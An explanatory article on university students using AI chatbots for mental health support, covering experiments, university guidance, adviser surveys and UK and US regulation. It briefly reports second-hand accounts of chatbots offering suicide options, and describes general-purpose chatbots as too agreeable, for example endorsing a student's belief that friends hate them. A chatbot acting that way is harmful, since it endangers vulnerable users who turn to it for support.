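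In March and April 2026, 768 college students in China each read a description of an imaginary chatbot from their university. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 192. One group's description included a privacy assurance that the chatbot would collect little personal information, protect it, explain how it was handled and not use identifiable details for unrelated purposes. Another group's included a warning that the chatbot was no substitute for professional care and that students in severe distress should contact a professional or the emergency services. A third group saw both messages, and the fourth saw neither.

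The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with statements about chatbots. "Calibrated trust" here means seeing the chatbot as useful while recognising its limits, and "overreliance" includes delaying professional help because the chatbot seems helpful enough.

| Messages in the description | Perceived privacy | Calibrated trust | Risk of overreliance | Intention to seek professional help |
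|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.34 | 3.34 | 3.10 | 3.34 |
| Privacy assurance | 3.92 | 3.55 | 3.03 | 3.39 |
| Warning | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.66 | 3.77 |
| Both | 4.04 | 3.98 | 2.42 | 3.96 |

The privacy assurance alone made students feel safer but hardly changed their intention to seek professional help. The warning raised that intention by 0.43 points and slightly increased calibrated trust instead of putting students off. Together, the two messages raised calibrated trust by 0.64 points, more than the 0.36-point sum of their separate effects.

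The warning's effect on seeking help may be much smaller in practice. The warning told students to contact a professional if they were in severe distress, and the questionnaire asked soon afterwards whether they would, so some were probably repeating what they had just read. Nobody used a real chatbot, and the researchers didn't follow up to see whether any of the students sought help.

The privacy result is more worrying. A few sentences of promises raised students' sense of privacy by more than half a point, although the students couldn't check whether the promises were true. A company that handled data badly could presumably get the same effect with the same promises. The researchers recommend telling students, before they type anything sensitive, whether the chatbot stores conversations, who can see them and how long they are kept. Students and regulators would then at least have specific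 claims to check.

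## What are universities and regulators doing?

The University of Bath gives its students much the same warning as the one in the Chinese experiment, but without the reassurance about privacy. Its Student Support team wrote the advice with guidance from the university's health researchers and feedback from students. The team doesn't ask students to avoid chatbots. It suggests using them for reflection but not for decisions, and mostly for tasks where a mistake would do little harm:

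- listing worries about a course before meeting an academic adviser
- finding simple words for how one has been feeling
- organising a week crowded with study, paid work and sport
- collecting ideas for better sleep or relaxation

The university advises students to check anything a chatbot tells them about medication, diagnosis, self-harm, eating or trauma with a qualified professional. It also advises them to talk to a person instead if using the chatbot leaves them more anxious, dependent or isolated.

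The university also warns students not to rely on AI in a crisis, treat it as a therapist or doctor, or follow its advice to stop medication or avoid professional help. About a third of the AI users in the Bath survey saw it as a personal therapist or coach, which is close to one of the uses the university warns against.

Students also shouldn't use AI to decide whether they need urgent help. This is probably the hardest rule to follow, because someone who asks a chatbot "is this bad enough to ring someone?" doesn't know whether they are in a crisis. It might be simpler to tell students to ring whenever they are unsure whether they should.

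To protect their privacy, the university tells students to leave out their full name, student number, address and phone number, and other people's names. It also tells them not to share highly personal or sensitive information, which is difficult to reconcile with its suggestion that they ask a chatbot to help describe their feelings. As a compromise, a student could reasonably describe their feelings but leave out anything that identifies them.

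The university says it doesn't monitor students' private use of AI, so it can't step in when a chatbot gives unsafe information. It also says it can't guarantee that chatbot information is safe, even if students follow all the university's advice. Its Student Support advisers can talk to students confidentially and take practical steps to keep them safe.

Nic Streatfield, director of student support and safeguarding at the University of Bath, said in the university's announcement that it developed the guidance because students were already using AI for wellbeing support. He considers AI useful but not a replacement for professional or crisis support. Lambert's team similarly wants universities to accept that students use these tools and to help students understand the risks.

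### What mental health advisers see

University mental health advisers have also noticed students using AI for support. Their professional body, the University Mental Health Advisers Network (UMHAN), surveyed its members about the 2024/25 academic year, and 128 of about 800 replied. Rachel Spacey, UMHAN's head of research, reports in Wonkhe that members' most common comment about students and AI was that students use it as a kind of counsellor or therapist, for anything from reassurance to managing anxiety.

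The advisers were divided. Some thought AI could be a useful form of self-help, but one had heard of a student using it "as a form of self harm", and another had heard of AI occasionally offering suicide options. These accounts are second-hand, and advisers mostly meet students who are already in difficulty, so the accounts don't show how often such things happen.

Of the advisers, 57% said their university had an AI policy or guidance for students, 29% were unsure, 4% said it had none and 4% said one was on the way. These figures don't show what share of universities have a policy, because several advisers may work at the same university and some work at more than one. The uncertainty among 29% of advisers is a problem because they can hardly explain a policy to a worried student if they don't know whether it exists.

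Most of these policies seem to be about assessment. Spacey writes that universities' discussions have largely left out the use of AI for mental health. In *When students turn to AI for wellbeing support* (2026), a blog post for the Higher Education Policy Institute think tank, Kieran Phelan, a geographer and senior tutor at the University of Nottingham, similarly argues that worries about ChatGPT-written essays dominate. Neither has counted the policies, but the emphasis is understandable because ChatGPT-written essays directly undermine degrees, while staff who mark work don't see students' conversations with AI about loneliness.

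Rules on assessment can affect mental health too. In the UMHAN survey, 38% of advisers had supported students whose university had sanctioned them for using AI. Some students were distressed because they felt falsely accused. Others had stopped using software that their disability allowance paid for, in case it counted as generative AI. A student who has had a misconduct hearing about ChatGPT may also be reluctant to tell university staff that they confide in it.

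### What a university could do

Written guidance is the cheapest response and the only one that can easily reach students who never contact a support service. The best evidence for it is the effect of the warning in the Chinese experiment. However, those students had just read the warning, whereas a student at Bath would have to remember a web page while upset. A university could repeat the main points on the sign-in page for its own Copilot accounts, but not in students' personal ChatGPT accounts.

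Training would help staff respond when students mention chatbots. One adviser in the UMHAN survey felt that the profession was "not really ahead of this" in knowing how to work with students who use AI as a therapist. Personal tutors, who usually have no mental health qualification, presumably know less. The case for training is based on comments like the adviser's, because neither Spacey nor Phelan cites a trial in which training staff made students safer.

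Counsellors could also ask about AI at the first appointment, as they already ask about alcohol or sleep. Many students won't bring it up themselves, and asking takes little time. However, only about one in ten Bath students use the university's support services in a year, and those with nobody to confide in may be the least likely to come.

A more ambitious option is to offer students a purpose-built tool that the university has checked. The Kai trial is the strongest evidence for this. *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*, from the counselling body NCPS, passes on a checklist from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. It includes what the product claims to do, whom it is for and whether there is evidence that it works. A university would also want to know who responds when a student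 is in danger, and what happens if the company shuts down the product.

Even a good tool may attract few students. Few of the Swiss students offered Safespace used it much, and some students interviewed at Bath were wary of a university's own app.

Phelan would rather universities became more human. He argues that services are overstretched and campuses have become lonelier, partly because of recorded lectures, anonymous mass teaching and the loss of places to meet. Students who can't get help from their university look for it online, most recently from chatbots. He cites a survey by HEPI and the education company Kortext in which around 15% of students used AI for companionship, advice or help with loneliness.

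The Canadian texting experiment, in which a fellow student reduced loneliness more than a chatbot did, supports part of this. Introducing first-years to one another is also much cheaper than counselling. But human contact doesn't always work better. The therapy groups in the Kai trial, for example, didn't reduce anxiety.

The number of extra counsellors a university would need depends on how many chatbot users would accept counselling. If 5,000 students at a university like Bath use AI for support, and one in ten of them would accept six counselling sessions, they would need 3,000 sessions a year. A counsellor who sees 20 students a week for 40 weeks provides 800 sessions, so the university would need about four more counsellors. If half of the 5,000 accepted, it would need about 19. Counsellors would not normally be available at two in the morning, when some students use chatbots.

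Issuing guidance on AI and asking students about their use of it at a first appointment cost little, so a university can do both without waiting for better evidence. Buying a tool or hiring counsellors leaves less money for other things, so the number of students who would benefit matters much more.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

Under UK law, software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does enough with the information it receives. The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance for manufacturers last updated in July 2026, explains how to apply both tests.

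Any generative AI chatbot easily passes the MHRA's functionality test, because the regulator counts processing information with AI as high functionality. Software fails the test if it only stores or passes on information, shows fixed content like the chapters of a digital book, or does calculations that a typical user could check.

Almost everything therefore depends on purpose. A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, for symptoms that a doctor could diagnose or would consider clinically relevant. The MHRA's examples show how much depends on what the maker says:

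| What the maker says the product does | Medical purpose? |
|---|---|
| Helps with poor sleep, but only below the level of a diagnosable condition | No |
| Helps with poor sleep, including sleep problems that are part of insomnia disorder or depression | Yes |
| Improves sleep and can prevent depression and anxiety | Yes |
| Reduces stress in people with epilepsy | Yes |
| Improves wellbeing, according to its website, but lowers the risk of depression, according to its social media | Yes |

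A maker can't avoid the rules just by adding a disclaimer. *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, guidance on software that takes notes for clinicians, says makers can't rely on a line such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if they make or imply medical claims elsewhere. The MHRA also treats a product as showing signs of a medical purpose if healthcare professionals regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression. A university counselling service that sent depressed students to a "wellbeing" app could therefore raise questions about the app's legal status.

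Makers of medical devices need evidence that their products are safe and work as intended. In Great Britain, a chatbot that offers treatment but not diagnosis would probably be in Class I, the lowest-risk category. Makers certify and register Class I products themselves. Northern Ireland follows EU rules, under which nearly all mental health software that counts as a device is at least Class IIa and needs approval from an independent body. Many app stores treat the UK as one market, so a company that sells through them has to satisfy both sets of rules.

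ChatGPT is not usually regulated as a medical device. The MHRA wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that language models are unlikely to be devices if they are only for general purposes and their developers make no medical claims. A student can get a course of CBT for depression by asking ChatGPT, but ChatGPT doesn't become a medical device unless OpenAI promotes it for such purposes.

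Whether general-purpose chatbots count as medical devices is debatable. The MHRA's newer guidance suggests checking a product's intended purpose against how people actually use it, and many people use these chatbots for their mental health. But if use alone were enough, a search engine or a notebook app might also count as a medical device.

The rules may change. A national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, published its recommendations in September 2026. BACP's *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026) welcomed the commission's emphasis on human relationships and argued that technology should complement human care rather than replace it. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This commits the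 government to act but doesn't itself change the law. In its July guidance, the MHRA was still developing the legal text on how to classify software.

### What online safety law adds

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services, whether or not they are medical products, to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including material that encourages suicide. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that the Act covers chatbots that search several websites, let users share content with one another, or can generate pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act, even if it gives a suicidal student the same reply as one that is covered.

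The government is now trying to close this gap. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, gave ministers the power to bring more chatbots under the online safety rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. On 8 December, the government began a consultation on how to close the gap, rather than whether to, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026).

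The consultation runs until 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), companies would have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine those that don't up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

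This would probably help with the most dangerous replies, but many replies that could harm a student are legal, such as those that agree that the student's friends all hate them, give poor advice about sleep or fail to suggest a GP. The Act gives children extra protection from legal but harmful content, but nearly all university students are adults. As of December 2026, a general-purpose chatbot can therefore be poor at mental health support without breaking either medical device or online safety law.

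The American states of Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed laws on AI and mental health in 2025. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI, and lets licensed therapists use it mainly for administrative and supporting work. Nevada bars companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but their makers must tell users that they are talking to AI and must limit what they do with users' data.

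The UK has no such ban. A chatbot with trial results like Kai's could go on sale there if it met the medical device rules, while Illinois would probably not let it offer therapy. But the Illinois and Nevada laws mainly concern products offered as therapy, so they leave a similar gap for general-purpose chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) criticises that kind of distinction, attributing the risks to the underlying technology and design, whether a company sells the product as a general assistant, a companion or a therapy bot.

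### What happened when Ash left the UK

If regulators are strict with purpose-built tools but don't regulate general-purpose chatbots, people may switch to the chatbots, which are less suitable. The best test of this so far is Slingshot AI's withdrawal of its purpose-built tool, Ash, from the UK market in January 2026. The company cited uncertainty about whether UK rules provided for wellbeing products that are not medical devices.

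Stamatis and colleagues emailed 7,415 randomly chosen people who had used Ash in its last 90 days, and 393 replied in February and March. Since Ash's withdrawal, 40% of respondents had turned to general-purpose AI for support, 34% to friends, family or a partner, 16% to a private therapist or counsellor and 15% to the NHS. These figures count every source a respondent had used, not only the main one.

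Few people who used general-purpose AI seem to have preferred it. Of these 157 people, 78% chose it because it was instantly available and 74% because it was free or cheap. Only 19% chose it because they found it more helpful than the alternatives. In written comments, 62 of 272 people described general-purpose tools as worse than Ash, often because the tools had poorer memory or were too agreeable, while 43 found them adequate or comparable. Eight people disguised their location to keep using Ash.

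Some people clearly did move from Ash to ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. The survey can't show how many, because Stamatis and colleagues didn't ask whether respondents already used general-purpose AI for support before Ash closed. In the Mental Health UK poll, about 24% of all UK adults had used general-purpose chatbots this way. People who had chosen an AI wellbeing app were probably keener on AI than most, so many of the 40% might already have been using ChatGPT.

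Those who replied had used Ash for a median of 10 sessions, compared with two among those who didn't, so many of the others may hardly have noticed its withdrawal. Stamatis and colleagues sensibly suggest comparing former users with people in countries where Ash remained available. If people who still had Ash used ChatGPT for support just as often, the withdrawal can't have been the main reason former users did so.

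It is also unclear whether losing Ash made people worse off. Of those who answered, 60% said their access to support had got worse, which is unsurprising after losing a free service. Some 42% said their wellbeing was worse than usual, compared with 26% who said it was better. There was no comparison group, so the wellbeing figures could reflect the time of year or the problems that had led people to Ash. Some 89% said they would probably use Ash again, but the question was about its return "under a clear well-being framework", and Ash's maker wants that kind of rule.

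People who favour strict rules can accept that some users switched and still argue for stricter rules on ChatGPT rather than looser rules for apps like Ash. HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026) reports that experts at the World Health Organization want governments and companies to address all generative AI, not only tools intended for mental health. An exemption for wellbeing apps would cover careless products as well as careful ones. The American Medical Association told Congress that well-designed, purpose-built tools could help patients, but it also warned of serious risks from a lack of safety protocols, according to Healthcare Dive.

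Slingshot AI withdrew Ash voluntarily, so it is a weak example of overly strict rules. Clearer guidance or quicker assessment might have kept it available without lowering the standard of evidence. The MHRA has been testing a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try new products under supervision, but as of July 2026 it had no separate route for AI wellbeing products.

Strict rules would be harder to apply to ChatGPT. Requiring OpenAI to prove that ChatGPT works as a treatment for depression would make little sense when most people use it for essays and emails. It would be more practical to require any widely used chatbot to pass independent tests of how it handles a crisis, including in long conversations. The December consultation doesn't propose this because it is about illegal content. For now, a company that builds a chatbot for anxious students faces stricter rules than a company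 with a general-purpose chatbot that many more of those students already use.
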